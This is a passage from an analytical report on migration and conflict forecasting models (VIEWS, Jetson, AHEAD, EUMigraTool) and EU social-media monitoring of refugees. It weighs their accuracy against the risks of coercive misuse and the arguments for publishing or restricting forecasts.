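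PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the project's funders, says that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts, partly for internal planning. VIEWS has also supplied training data for a forecasting contest run by Canada's defence department and armed forces, and helped to evaluate the entries. PRIO says that the partnership does not involve operational use of the forecasts. The contest shows military interest in the methods, but it is not evidence of coercive use.

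Aid organisations use VIEWS too. FAO is working with the VIEWS team on a conflict index that could be used to release money before a food crisis. OCHA's Humanitarian Data Exchange, a public website for crisis data, recorded more than 5,500 downloads of VIEWS datasets by over 2,300 users in 2025.

### UNHCR's models

The Somali model that Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz tested was a later stage of Jetson, a project that UNHCR launched in 2017. Jetson began with field research that identified ten main causes of displacement, according to Migration Data Portal's *Project Jetson*.

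Jetson's public website aggregated expected arrivals into three levels, "moderate", "high" and "critical", which were too coarse for deciding how much food to load. UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation initiative, helped extend the forecasts from one month to three and built a second dashboard for internal use, where users could compare all the models' predictions, explore the input data and check how well the models had performed.

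UNHCR's *Project Jetson* claimed that Jetson's third version predicted regional arrivals with 75% to 99% accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz's finding that no machine-learning model beat a plain average of earlier months when forecasting three months ahead. The two tests covered different versions and perhaps different horizons, but the website did not explain its percentages well enough for readers to compare the results. UNHCR's public code repository warned that anyone relying on the predictions did so at their own risk.

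UNHCR also planned to release Jetson as a package that its country offices, and in some cases individuals, could run themselves. This would have made access much harder to control, because people with the software could produce forecasts without visiting UNHCR's website. Smith's *Quantifying the effects of climate and conflict on forced displacement* reports that Jetson is no longer in operational use.

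A newer model, UNHCR's *CLIFDEW-GRID* (2025), covers a much larger area. It divides East, Central and West Africa into about 6,220 squares and predicts displacement six months ahead from climate, conflict and population data. It places each square in one of six ranges, from no displaced people in a month to more than 500. The top range has no upper limit, so squares with 600 and 60,000 displaced people would fall in the same range.

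The model chose the right range 79.5% of the time, compared with 73.7% for a forecast that nothing would change. But UNHCR limited the exercise to the 1,785 squares with some past displacement, so the result doesn't show how well the model would predict flight from a place where nobody had fled before, where an early warning might be most valuable.

UNHCR presented the method and scores at an online technical workshop in March 2025. It intends the tool for its own staff, other aid agencies and "stakeholders", which could include governments. The presentation includes no rule on who may see the forecasts for individual squares.

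UNHCR has been open about the method of another model, which estimates the risk of large refugee flows from each country one, three and six months ahead. *An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement* (Henningsen, 2025) reports Brier scores between 0.08 and 0.16, with better scores for larger flows. The model tends to be overconfident when it predicts a sudden increase. Henningsen therefore recommends using it to support decisions rather than to trigger aid automatically.

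*Modeling Population Movements under Uncertainty at the Border in Humanitarian Crises* (De Nieves Gutiérrez de Rubalcava, Sánchez Piñeiro and colleagues, 2022) describes a UNHCR tool that predicts arrivals at the border between Brazil and Venezuela 30 days ahead and simulates how quickly shelters would fill. UNHCR restricted access to the tool because some of the data were sensitive, but also set up a public site. Staff could easily share the simulation with outsiders because it did not use the sensitive data.

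They also gave evidence from this work to the Brazilian authorities, who decide whether to open new shelters. According to De Nieves Gutiérrez de Rubalcava and colleagues, this helped turn a political decision into a technical negotiation. A rule against sharing any forecast with governments would have prevented this protective use.

### The Danish Refugee Council's models

Foresight, the council's national model, averages the results of linear models and gradient-boosted trees. The linear models add up the weighted effects of the indicators, and the trees combine many small decision rules, each correcting the errors of earlier ones. In *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning*, Kjærum and Madsen tested Foresight on 214 past cases in 26 countries and found an average error of 19% and a median error of 11%.

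They also compared Foresight with the displacement figures in 123 humanitarian response plans. The plans were wrong by an average of 23% and Foresight by 19%, a modest improvement. Foresight underestimated displacement in 60% of its forecasts. Both comparisons rely on official counts, which may be wrong.

AHEAD, short for Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement, makes the local forecasts. The council began developing it in 2020 for the border region of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger. The central equation is:

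D(s, t) = D(s, t − 1) + βx(t) + ε(t)

D(s, t) is the number of displaced people in area *s* in month *t*. The model starts from the previous month's number and adds the effect of current conditions, *x*, such as violence, food prices and vegetation in the area and its neighbours. The weights, β, come from past data, and ε is random error. If a province has 20,000 displaced people and conditions add 450 a month, the forecast after three months would be 21,350.

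The model uses the same weights for every place and period, which lets it learn from patchy data but could make it miss local differences. In 315 tests on past data from Burkina Faso, its average error was 15%, compared with 21% for assuming either that nothing would change or that the earlier trend would continue. In the quarter of cases where displacement rose fastest, its average error was 34%.

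For anticipatory action, what matters is whether the forecast crosses the trigger. Kjærum and Madsen tested a trigger of 1,200 more displaced people:

| | Displacement rose by more than 1,200 | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted such a rise | 102 | 44 |
| Model did not predict it | 53 | 116 |

The model was right in 69% of cases. It missed about a third of the large increases, and 30% of its alarms were false. With a trigger of 10,000 people, it would have been right 90% of the time, but this is partly because increases that large are rare, so doing nothing is usually correct.

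The council used this approach in Akobo, a town in South Sudan near the Ethiopian border. Most displacement there comes from fighting between the Lou Nuer and Murle communities, which VIEWS's current model would leave out. The plan begins when the displacement model predicts that at least 1,000 more people will be displaced. Staff then assess needs and identify the households that would need help. If people on the outskirts also feel unsafe or start moving into town, local peace committees try to calm tensions. If cattle raids, abductions and killings increase and young men disappear from the markets, the council steps up peace talks, warns communities and moves relief supplies into place.

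There is weak evidence that a response of this kind helped. The reporting form that PRIO filled in for its funder contains an example answer about Akobo. According to this answer, forecasts of higher risk in May 2024 led to talks involving more than 200 local leaders, young people and officials, after which Akobo had 2,800 fewer displaced people than neighbouring areas. The answer does not name the organisation involved, but it closely matches the council's plan. However, fighting may have been worse in the neighbouring areas for other reasons.

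Kjærum and Madsen warn that if one side in a conflict obtained a forecast, it might attack first to prevent an attack on itself. Local authorities might also think aid workers were encouraging people to leave. Sharing the forecast with those authorities could reassure them, but would be dangerous if they were taking part in the conflict. Kjærum and Madsen therefore recommend judging each place separately and working with local peace committees, religious organisations and charities.

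The Danish Refugee Council is also cautious about warning the people at risk, because a false alarm could lead families to flee or sell their belongings needlessly. It would warn communities only when both the forecast and local signs pointed to displacement. That caution is reasonable, since 30% of alarms in the Burkina Faso test were false. But it means aid workers may know about a risk before the people who face it.

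The early steps of such a plan can reveal the forecast or create new risks. An armed group that found supplies stored along an escape route could infer where the council expects people to go. If attackers obtained a list of vulnerable households drawn up before an attack, it could be more dangerous than the forecast. Kjærum and Madsen report no such misuse.

### The case for publication

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. The comparison on the Kenya–Somalia border was possible because anyone can obtain VIEWS forecasts. In *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (2024), Rød, Gåsste and Hegre call for better access to the data and code behind such systems. An agency could still allow this scrutiny without giving armed groups any lead time by publishing each forecast after the period it covers has passed. This would work well for research, but would not help a small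 charity that needed the warning in time to act.

Hegre and colleagues had such organisations in mind when they made VIEWS public. Small charities and groups in the affected countries rarely have their own forecasting teams, and an agency might not think to include them on a list of approved users. But public access does not ensure that they benefit. PRIO rated the involvement of local and national organisations in its work at only two out of five, and the download figures do not show how many users were local. A peace committee in Akobo would probably learn more from an aid worker explaining a forecast than from a large online dataset.

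Publication can also reduce the advantage of powerful institutions. Governments and international bodies build their own warning systems but cannot publish the results. In *VIEWS*, Hegre (2024) identified this as the gap that the project could fill. Hegre and colleagues hoped that critics could use accurate public forecasts to challenge official assessments, and that governments would find it harder to claim ignorance. A public system based abroad is also harder to suppress. Sudan's government could withdraw from the IPC, but it has no role in the Oslo project that would let it delay a forecast.

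Governments can combine public forecasts with their secret intelligence, so publication does not remove their advantage, but restricting access could easily increase it. Britain, Germany and Canada would probably qualify for access to a restricted version of VIEWS, while a small Sudanese charity might not.

### The case for restriction

Like Kjærum and Madsen, Hegre and colleagues considered the danger that a forecast could prompt a violent attempt to pre-empt a conflict. They wrote, "We do not believe this is a great danger", arguing that local governments know much more about their own territory than a system based on public data. This argument is convincing for a government with informers and troops in the area, especially if the forecast mainly predicts conflict where people have recently been fighting.

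This argument is less convincing for a neighbouring state or a small armed group with poorer information. It will also weaken if forecasts improve, because a government can learn from a public forecast once it is accurate enough to give the government reason to doubt its own intelligence. A government that only wants to justify an attack it has already decided on does not need new information.

The risk also depends on what the forecast describes. A VIEWS square might help a commander decide which district to reinforce, but it is too large to identify a building or a camp. A local forecast of displacement can indicate where civilians will gather, which is more useful to someone who wants to stop or attack them. The case for restriction is therefore stronger for AHEAD than for VIEWS or Foresight, particularly where authorities or armed groups are hostile to the people likely to flee.

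PRIO gave itself the highest mark for responsible data practices because its project uses only public information and handles no personal data. These practices protect individuals' privacy but do not prevent harm to groups.

Restriction has a practical advantage because an agency can publish a forecast later but cannot take it back once it is out. OCHA could not take back the hospital coordinates it had sent to Russia. Forecasts go out of date faster than coordinates, but a warning about the next three months could be useful to an attacker for most of that time. Some developers have restricted a whole tool, such as the EUMigraTool, which is reserved for aid groups.

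Keeping a forecast secret is difficult when other people can make a similar one. Rød and colleagues found that different systems largely agreed on which countries were at highest risk, so hiding one national forecast would conceal little. AHEAD's code and many of its inputs are public. Making a current forecast still takes up-to-date data and some skill, so the council's caution offers some protection, but a determined government could probably make its own.

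### What the absence of documented misuse can show

There is no known documented case of anyone using VIEWS, Jetson, CLIFDEW-GRID, Foresight or AHEAD coercively, though Hegre and colleagues, and Kjærum and Madsen, warn that such misuse could happen.

This absence is weak evidence of safety, because the people who make the models often do not know how others use them. PRIO says that political sensitivities mean it is "rarely made privy to how the forecasts are used", even by governments it knows use them. Someone who downloads a public file does not have to report what they do with it, and an army that used one to plan an attack would have good reason to keep that secret.

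A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether misuse would come to light. Suppose someone starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that one of these forecasts has contributed to an attack or a border closure. If there were only a 10% chance of such misuse becoming public, hearing of no cases should reduce the estimate only slightly:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18

If misuse had an 80% chance of becoming public, the estimate would fall to about 5%. These numbers are invented, but the first case seems closer to what PRIO describes. The lack of reports is better evidence against open, routine misuse, such as officials regularly citing VIEWS when they close a border, because journalists and aid groups would probably notice it.

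The models have also had different opportunities to cause harm. VIEWS has been public for eight years, so its record is stronger evidence about harm than that of CLIFDEW-GRID, which UNHCR presented only in 2025. Jetson's record covers one country, and its public site showed little detail.

The same lack of information makes benefits hard to establish. PRIO gave its project three out of five for contributing to earlier or better-targeted aid, but acknowledged that it could not tell what decisions organisations had made with the forecasts. The FAO project may provide better evidence, because it aims to build VIEWS forecasts into formal rules for releasing money. FAO had not launched the scheme by February 2026. If the scheme goes ahead, its records could show when a forecast led to aid, but not what other readers did with the same forecast.

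## The EU asylum agency's monitoring of refugees' social media

The European Asylum Support Office (EASO) was an EU agency in Malta that helped member states run their asylum systems. In 2017 its staff began searching social media for posts about journeys to Europe. EASO sent its reports on refugees' routes directly to recipients that included police and border agencies, so it knew who received them, whereas the researchers behind VIEWS rarely learn who uses their forecasts. Two years later the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies use personal data, banned the project and gave its reasons in a letter to the agency, *Formal consultation on EASO's social media monitoring reports* (2019).

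The reports described which routes people were discussing and how opinion was changing. Unlike the agency's models of asylum claims, they did not give numerical forecasts. But someone who knows which route people plan to take can predict where they will arrive, and the EDPS treated that kind of prediction as a danger in itself.

### How the monitoring worked

EU governments had already called for monitoring of internet content in March 2016, as part of their campaign against migrant smuggling, according to EMN Belgium's *The Use of Social Media in the Fight Against Migrant Smuggling*.

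EASO staff searched groups and channels by hand, using keywords that were often slang. The agency's own record of the project, EASO (2019), lists four platforms (Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Twitter) and twelve languages: Arabic, Pashto, Dari, Urdu, Turkish, Russian, Tigrinya, Kurmanji Kurdish, Pidgin English, Hausa, Edo and French. The "targeted audiences" were potential asylum seekers, people who had already applied, diaspora communities, smugglers, traffickers and dealers in documents. The same search could therefore return posts from both asylum seekers and smugglers.

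The analysts translated posts in their heads and reported on shifts in routes, smugglers' offers, and what people thought of EU asylum rules. Fanta wrote in *Data watchdog raps EU asylum body for snooping*, an article for the news site EUobserver, that the agency sent out these reports every week. Some findings were oddly precise, such as a statement in one sample report that 195 people from Nigeria who had hoped to cross from Libya to Europe had gone home voluntarily. The EDPS objected that posts could be false and that authorities might rely on them in decisions with severe consequences.

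In April 2019 EASO gave the EDPS a list of everyone outside the agency who received the reports:

| Type of recipient | Recipients |
|---|---|
| National authorities | Mainly ministries and asylum agencies, in 28 countries |
| EU police, border and justice agencies | Europol, Frontex, Eurojust |
| Other EU bodies | Commission, Council, Parliament, diplomatic service, Joint Research Centre, Satellite Centre, Fundamental Rights Agency |
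| International organisations | UNHCR, the UN migration agency IOM, Interpol, and IGC, a forum where governments discuss migration |

UNHCR could use news of a route to send help or warnings, and Frontex could use it to send patrols. Refugees had little chance of finding this out. EASO's record lists the recipients of the data as "N/A". Its description of the project's purpose names UNHCR, IOM, IGC and Interpol, but refers to Frontex and Europol only as "EU Agencies".

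### The Supervisor's decision

EASO asked the EDPS for advice in December 2018, shortly after appointing a data protection officer. The project had begun in 2017 without an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data an organisation uses.

The EDPS found that no law authorised the monitoring. EASO had cited several provisions of its founding regulation as a legal basis, repeatedly relying on Article 9(3), which required it to analyse data on any sudden arrival of large numbers of people and ensure that governments and the Commission exchanged information quickly. The EDPS answered that the monitoring was long-term and did not depend on a sudden arrival, that searching social media was different from exchanging information between governments, and that gathering information on smuggling and trafficking fell outside EASO's mandate.

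EASO had also described its purpose too narrowly. It stated in its sample reports that it had collected the information "for the sole purpose of analyzing the discourse among these communities", without mentioning that member states and the Commission used the reports to manage immigration. The EDPS added that sharing them with Interpol raised serious questions of its own. EASO's impact assessment did mention alerting migration authorities to new developments, but EASO supplied it only in June 2019. A purpose that covers only the analysis doesn't limit what recipients do with the reports, so nobody could have accused Frontex of breaching it.

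EASO insisted that its reports contained no personal data, and said that staff blurred images of visas. But a sample weekly report it gave the EDPS contained email addresses and a phone number. The EDPS did not say whose they were. Staff deleted their browsing history every week, but EASO kept the reports for five years by default.

The ban dates from 30 September 2019, according to EASO's record. The EDPS published the letter in November under the title *Social media monitoring reports* (2019). The ban was temporary, and the EDPS imposed it because the monitoring lacked a legal basis, not because it rejected such monitoring in principle. It noted that member states were keen on the monitoring and suggested that lawmakers explicitly authorise it in the new regulation they were drafting, with safeguards for the people concerned.

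### Group harm

The EDPS saw, as Angenendt and Koch did later, that removing names from a report does not protect the group it describes. EASO had thought that a report without personal data could not hurt anyone.

Data protection law mainly gives people control over data about themselves, such as the right to see it, correct it or object to its use. But analysts can compare what many members of a group do and draw conclusions about the group. The EDPS, quoting a book on group privacy, warned that analysts could work out a group's likely movements or reaction to an event. This could put the group at risk even if the analysts had obtained and handled every post lawfully.

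Suppose 300 Tigrinya speakers in one city post about a new road to the coast, and an analyst reports, without naming anyone, that Tigrinya speakers are switching to it. Police could then stop every Tigrinya speaker they find there, including people who have never used social media. The report would have been the same if one of the 300 had objected to the use of a post. People who never posted have no data to correct or withdraw, so rights to do so cannot help them. Aggregation does not help much either, because police need only the language and the road, and the aggregate report contains both.

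In this invented example, the analyst is right. The EDPS also worried about mistaken conclusions, because a small number of posts, chosen by language and keyword, may give a false picture of a whole community. The authorities may then treat everyone in that community according to the false picture. In its impact assessment, EASO had answered "no" when asked whether the project could lead to discrimination, and the EDPS could see no explanation for that answer.

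The letter does not identify any group that authorities stopped because of a report, and the book it quotes uses refugee movements as a "hypothetical illustration" of the danger. The argument also applies to predictions made to help people, such as UNHCR's forecasts of arrivals in Somalia, so the danger depends largely on who receives them.

In its recommendations on group harm, the EDPS told EASO to keep revising its keywords and languages, and encouraged it to find further safeguards. These recommendations did not limit who could receive the reports. With a shorter list of keywords, analysts would read fewer people's posts, but they could still reach the same conclusion about Tigrinya speakers.

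### Posts meant to help people travel

The EDPS observed that users had shared much of this information to make movement easier, while EASO's reports helped to control movement. EASO had therefore repurposed the posts in a way that worked against the people who wrote them. For example, a post telling friends that a crossing is open could help a border force decide where to send guards.

EASO argued that users could reasonably expect the monitoring, because EU leaders had spoken publicly about combating abuse of the asylum system. The EDPS doubted that these speeches had reached the people EASO was watching, most of whom came from outside the EU. EASO's own assessment also undermined the argument, because it rated the likelihood that users were not immediately aware of the monitoring as three on a scale of one to four.

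The EDPS warned of a chilling effect, in which people who know that the authorities are reading may stop posting. Users could then miss warnings about dishonest smugglers or dangerous crossings. The EDPS recommended publishing a notice about the monitoring in every language that EASO covered. That would have been fairer to users, but it might also have led more of them to stop posting.

### The convoy claim

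The repurposing is well documented, but the evidence that it led to coercive use is much weaker. The most specific claim comes from Akkerman's *Border Labs* (2026), published by the Transnational Institute (TNI), a research and campaign group. Akkerman writes that, according to a spokesperson, EASO's project led to a "convoy of hope" being intercepted at the Greek-Bulgarian border. The convoy was hundreds of people from Afghanistan, Iran and Pakistan, and the authorities used tear gas to stop it.

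Akkerman's only source for this is Fanta's article, so the claim goes back to one spokesperson, presumably EASO's. The civil liberties group Statewatch quotes the article's introduction, where Fanta attributes a more modest claim to the agency, that its reports helped to detect migrants on their way to Europe. Detecting migrants is not the same as stopping them, and the agency had good reason to stress the usefulness of its project, which had just been banned.

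News reports from April 2019 describe what was probably the same convoy, but in a different place. Dawn reported that police used tear gas on a crowd of mostly Pakistani, Afghan and Iranian refugees who called themselves the "Convoy of Hope". According to DW (2019), they had gathered in a field at Diavata, on the edge of Thessaloniki, and wanted to cross into North Macedonia. The mention of Bulgaria may come from an earlier stage of the plan. IranWire traces the campaign to February, when Iraqi and Syrian refugees in Turkey announced they would gather in Edirne, a Turkish city near both the Greek and Bulgarian borders.

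The Greek police could easily have found the crowd without EASO, because people had discussed the plan openly for about two months. Hundreds had been in the field since the day before the tear gas, according to Euronews' *Greek police fire tear gas at migrants as border convoy grows* (2019), and by the next morning they had put up more than 100 tents. EASO may well have warned the Greek authorities earlier, but there is no known public evidence that the police acted on an EASO report. The interception is therefore an official's claim, which Akkerman repeats at second hand, rather than a documented case of coercive use.

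The same posts also gave aid workers a reason to act, because the rumour that the border would open was false. The New Arab reported that UNHCR tried to dispel it and warned of the dangers of crossing illegally. UNHCR was on EASO's list of recipients, but its staff could just as easily have heard the rumour in the camps. One of the project's stated aims was to spot false information about the asylum system, and this work could have protected people.

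### Frontex and national authorities

In September 2019, the month of the ban, Frontex invited bids for a similar project. It planned to pay a company up to €400,000 to track people on social media, including "civil society and diaspora communities" in the EU, according to Privacy International's *#PrivacyWins*. *Beyond the Border* (Chelioudakis, 2026) describes a plan to predict irregular migration and warn Frontex of political, economic and security developments that might affect it.

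Privacy International asked whether Frontex had checked that this was legal, and Frontex cancelled the tender in November. Chelioudakis attributes the cancellation to questions from journalists and campaigners. The questions probably contributed, since the EDPS had just banned EASO's project on legal grounds, but Privacy International itself called the cancellation mysterious.

Greece's coast guard later bought software with similar aims. Its tender, which a researcher uncovered in February 2022, was for a system that could profile users and predict migration towards Greece. The software also had to run bots that imitated human users and store the contents of Telegram groups with up to 10,000 members. It was part of a €726,000 computer upgrade that the EU helped to fund. The tender did not specify what the coast guard would use the data for. Greece's data protection authority opened an investigation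 in February 2022, but the suppliers still delivered the software in March 2023. In July 2026 it was still unclear whether the coast guard had used it. Chelioudakis heads one of the groups that complained to the authority, but the Greek government's online register also records the purchase.

Other authorities have continued to study migrants' online activity. Statewatch noted that Europol and Frontex jointly reported on smugglers' use of digital tools in 2021. The Austrian Interior Ministry has published an analysis of posts about leaving Iraq and Afghanistan, living in Turkey and travelling on to Europe. Three analysts produced the analysis using Talkwalker, a commercial monitoring tool.

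In the summer of 2026, false claims on social media that the border was open helped draw crowds to the Spanish exclave of Ceuta. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, responded by asking social media companies to monitor their platforms more closely for misinformation, according to DW (2026). As at Diavata, correcting the rumour early could have kept people out of danger.

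### The successor agency

The European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) replaced EASO in January 2022. The EDPS had examined a draft of the regulation that created it. Under the draft, the agency would base its analysis on information from member states, EU bodies, UNHCR and similar organisations. The EDPS concluded that these sources did not include social media, and asked lawmakers to add a reference to publicly available sources. Lawmakers adopted the final regulation two years later, so the EDPS's reading of the draft does not establish what the EUAA may do now.

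There is no known public evidence that the EUAA had resumed monitoring routes by 2026. The EUAA's *Data Protection Record Social Media Platforms* (2024, updated May 2025) gives the purposes of the agency's social media work as communication and providing information. It lists Talkwalker and a similar company, Meltwater, among the firms that process data for the agency. The EUAA therefore has access to a tool that Austria used to study routes, but press offices also use such tools to follow news about their own organisations.

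The agency also runs a network of experts on open-source intelligence (information gathered from public sources). Only people nominated by their governments can enter the network's website, according to EUAA (2024). Asylum officials can use such methods to check an applicant's story, so the network's existence does not show that the agency monitors routes. However, published records might not reveal a new project quickly, since EASO had been monitoring social media for about a year or more before it consulted the EDPS.

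## The EUMigraTool: a migration forecast reserved for aid groups

EASO sent its reports on refugees' routes to police and border agencies as well as to the UN. The EUMigraTool predicted how many asylum seekers would arrive in EU countries. The researchers who built it tried to keep police and border agencies from using it by offering it only to registered aid groups and municipalities.

The tool came from ITFLOWS, a research project that ran from September 2020 until 2023. The EU gave it about €5 million from a security research programme. The Autonomous University of Barcelona coordinated the 14 partners, including the Italian branches of the Red Cross and Oxfam. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official summary, the tool's two tasks were to predict arrivals and to identify where tensions might arise between migrants and EU citizens.

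### From news headlines to a monthly range

*Developing AI predictive migration tools to enhance humanitarian support* (Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos, 2024) explains how the tool predicted asylum applications a month ahead. Blasi Casagran coordinated the project, and Stavropoulos worked at the Greek research centre that developed the software.

Every week the software downloaded news headlines from GDELT, a public database of world news, and translated them into English. It removed the names of countries and news outlets, because these could have biased the next steps, and kept only nouns, verbs and adjectives. It then turned the remaining words into numbers.

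A topic model sorted these headlines into topics by finding words that tend to appear together. It might put "troops", "shelling" and "ceasefire" in one topic, for example, and "prices", "fuel" and "wages" in another. The model then calculated each topic's share of the news. If the first topic grew from 20% of the news about Mali to 45%, that could be a sign that more people would soon leave.

Finally, a small neural network combined the topic shares with Eurostat's records of past asylum applications to estimate how many people from one country would apply for asylum in another the following month. Eurostat's figures arrive two to three months late, so the headlines were the model's only up-to-date information. The tool gave a range that should contain the true number 90% of the time. Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos give the example of 100 to 150 people arriving in Italy from Mali, 60% of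 them women, which an aid group could use to estimate how many beds and what supplies to prepare.

Seventeen aid groups in Spain, Italy and Greece helped design and test the tool. Some said a month's notice was enough to arrange interpreters or legal advice, but not to find more staff and equipment. The developers therefore added forecasts three to five months ahead.

### Uneven accuracy

The developers measured accuracy by the median relative error:

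MdRE = median(|*y* − *ŷ*| / *y*)

Here *y* is the number of people who applied for asylum and *ŷ* is the number the model predicted. Suppose 100, 110 and 400 people apply in three successive months, and the model predicts 90, 121 and 160. The errors are 10%, 10% and 60%, so the median is 10%. The developers chose the median because a few extreme errors hardly affect it. But in this example the 60% error falls in the month when applications nearly quadrupled, when an aid group would most need a good forecast.

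Researchers tested the model on past data for seven countries of origin and eight European destinations, or 56 pairs. They rated a median error of up to 20% as very good, 21% to 30% as good, 31% to 40% as poor and anything higher as extremely poor. The model did well for pairs with a very large number of applicants. For pairs with very few, the results were either extremely good or extremely bad, because relative error is unstable at such small numbers. For example, if the model predicts four applicants and two apply, the error is 100%.

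Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos tested the model on two periods, March 2018 to September 2019 and March 2018 to June 2022, found similar results, and concluded that it was reliable over time. But the second period includes all of the first, so some similarity was inevitable.

The paper's main claim is that the EUMigraTool reached "up to 80% accuracy in all the predictions", but "up to" describes its best results rather than its typical ones. The paper also doesn't compare the tool with a simple forecast that next month will be like the last. Such a forecast might do nearly as well for large, steady flows.

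### Warnings from inside the project

Members of the project's own ethics board were among the first to warn of misuse, in two draft reports from 2021 which the French investigative outlet Disclose obtained. According to Disclose's *Predicting migration flows with artificial intelligence* (2022), they warned in the first report that people could use the tool's information for "stigmatising, discriminating, harassing, or intimidating individuals". In the second, they warned that governments might use the data to create "ghettos of migrants", and that news of coming arrivals could increase hate speech.

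Alexandra Xanthaki, a board member, complained at an online symposium in September 2021 that the technical partners seemed to be ignoring the board's work on human rights. Alexander Kjærum, an analyst at the Danish Refugee Council who sat on the project's users board, saw a big risk that governments would use the information to "throw up more barbed wire".

The consortium replied that the reports were only drafts, which the European Commission had not approved, but this did not address the warnings in them. In a longer reply, which Akkerman quotes, the consortium accepted that misuse could have unintended consequences. It said its legal and ethical teams were working to prevent this and would "identify and condemn misuse".

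The project also had an Independent Ethics Board of three outside experts, who took a more favourable view. In *GEN-Requirement No.6*, Mitrou, Fee and Poblet (2022) judged the project very positively and praised its "strong safeguards". But they had also asked the developers to explain how they would reduce the risk of misuse and to draw up a plan for audits. They objected to using disclaimers in place of explanations, and added that someone with no bad intentions could do significant harm by taking a wrong forecast literally.

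Many of the safeguards that Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos list in their discussion of misuse protect the tool's users and anyone whose data the project holds. They include consent forms, encryption, anonymisation and separate databases for personal data. None of these would stop an authorised user from forwarding a forecast to the police.

### The open letter

In September 2022, thirteen organisations and six academics called on the consortium to withdraw the tool. The digital rights group Access Now drafted their letter, according to Statewatch's *Using AI tools to predict migration flows*. The consortium had tested a first version and was deciding whether to launch it fully.

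Access Now's *Open letter to the ITFlows Consortium* accepted that the tool was meant only for humanitarian purposes, but argued that it would still help build the infrastructure for predicting migration and that there was no adequate protection against border authorities exploiting it. The signatories believed no safeguard could reduce the risk enough. They also noted that members of the European Parliament wanted the AI Act, then under negotiation, to ban predictive systems that could lead authorities to stop people at borders.

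They also argued that Europe treats migrants badly because it criminalises migration and those who help migrants, not because it lacks information. Angenendt, Koch and Tjaden (2023) offer some support for this in *Predicting Irregular Migration*, where they recall that politicians paid too little attention to plenty of signs before 2015 that more people would travel to the EU from Jordan, Lebanon and Turkey. The argument applies less well to the aid groups that tested the tool, several of which said that forecasts would help them ask funders for money earlier.

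The signatories feared misuse but named no case in which an authority had used the tool to stop anyone. Blasi Casagran, the coordinator, told Disclose that nobody would misuse the software and that it would improve the "allocation of the resources" for people who arrived. But Blasi Casagran could not guarantee that nobody would misuse it, because a forecast can spread well beyond the people who first receive it.

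### Frontex and the project

Frontex had followed the project since its early days. Akkerman reports that Blasi Casagran presented ITFLOWS to Frontex, the Commission and national governments at a workshop on border security research in May 2021. Disclose reports that Frontex supplied the project with data and named it among the EU research projects with the most operational and innovative "potential".

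The extent of Frontex's contact with the project is disputed. Someone who had interviewed the coordinator asked Frontex for its documents on the project, and said the coordinator had described a close collaboration that included data sharing. Frontex released 20 emails, a presentation and an assessment of research projects, and said a second search had found nothing more. Its reply is in *PAD Confirmatory application*, published on FragDenStaat, a German freedom-of-information site. The emails prove there was contact, but it is hard to judge from their number how close it was.

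The Italian Red Cross said that the grant agreement named Frontex only as a source of open data, not as a user. But Akkerman found Frontex listed as a member of the users board in an early project report, though not on the project's website. The entry may have been a mistake or an abandoned plan, and it doesn't show that Frontex ever received a forecast from the tool.

### Access for aid groups only

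The developers approved users case by case and gave each a personal identifier. All the aid groups that answered the project's survey wanted this to continue. The system lets the developers see what each user searches for, and they could presumably close a suspicious-looking account. But they cannot track a forecast once a user has copied it into an email.

Municipalities were a weak point in the rule, because they are public authorities themselves. A town could use a forecast to prepare housing or argue for keeping asylum seekers away. CORDIS lists municipalities among the intended users, but Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos, writing after the project ended, describe access as limited to humanitarian and civil society groups.

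The charities' own statements also made the project's purpose less clear. The Italian Red Cross told Disclose that it had interviewed 30 people for the project, and that the Italian authorities would use the results to study migrants' routes and reasons for travelling. The model of asylum applications used news and statistics, not interviews, so the two accounts do not directly contradict each other. But migrants who agreed to speak to a charity might reasonably have objected to helping a government study their routes.

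The restriction also withheld less than it seemed to. The developers kept the code and the forecasts private, but they had published their method, and GDELT and Eurostat are open to everyone. The EU's asylum agency already had a model that used GDELT, internet searches and Frontex's records of border crossings. It predicted asylum applications for four-week periods, much as the EUMigraTool did. Angenendt and colleagues report that Frontex was developing its own model of migration routes, with a horizon of about three months. The EUMigraTool would have given these agencies another forecast to compare with their own, but they did not depend on it.

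The Danish Refugee Council chose a different safeguard for its own forecasts. It had planned to predict where displaced people would go, but it feared political misuse and decided to forecast only how many would leave their homes, so there would be no forecast of destinations to leak. The EUMigraTool could not do the same and still serve its purpose, because an aid group in Italy needs to know how many people will come to Italy.

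### What the public summaries gave away

Policymakers could not use the tool, but the project published reports for them every six months. Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos describe these as short analyses of the tool's main trends, with case studies and patterns in countries of origin and transit. They do not say whether the reports included any of the monthly ranges.

Even if they did, a prediction for one month would usually have been out of date by the time a half-yearly report appeared, so a border force could not have used it to decide where to send patrols the following week. Delay and aggregation together were a sensible protection against this kind of coercive use.

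It offered less protection against slower uses. If a report showed that more Malians were travelling through a particular North African country, the EU could use that finding to negotiate with the country to stop them, and such negotiations take months anyway. The same finding could also lead a donor to pay for shelters there. As with EASO's reports, removing names would not protect the Malians as a group.

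The project also presented five policy briefs, and more than 20 policymakers attended a workshop on them in September 2023. Restricted access to the tool stopped outsiders from running their own searches, but many of the project's broader findings were meant to reach governments.

### Funding and the end of development

The Commission, which funded the project, and Frontex both expressed interest in wider use of the tool, according to Angenendt and colleagues. The consortium refused to widen access, but it needed money to continue after 2023. In background conversations in January 2023, members of the consortium said that their dependence on EU funding put them under pressure to give EU agencies access.

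This evidence comes from unnamed people, and Akkerman's later account of the pressure relies on the same conversations. It is still fairly convincing because the speakers were describing a weakness in their own project. However, there is no evidence that the consortium gave in to the pressure. Blasi Casagran had said publicly that the project did not want money from Frontex or from governments, although the EU was already funding it.

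The consortium looked for a larger organisation to take over the tool. Its early list of possible partners included UNHCR's Jetson and the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight, but also an EASO early-warning system. The consortium approached the Danish Refugee Council, which was interested at first, but its headquarters lacked the staff and resources for another project. Some of the aid groups suggested running the tool together.

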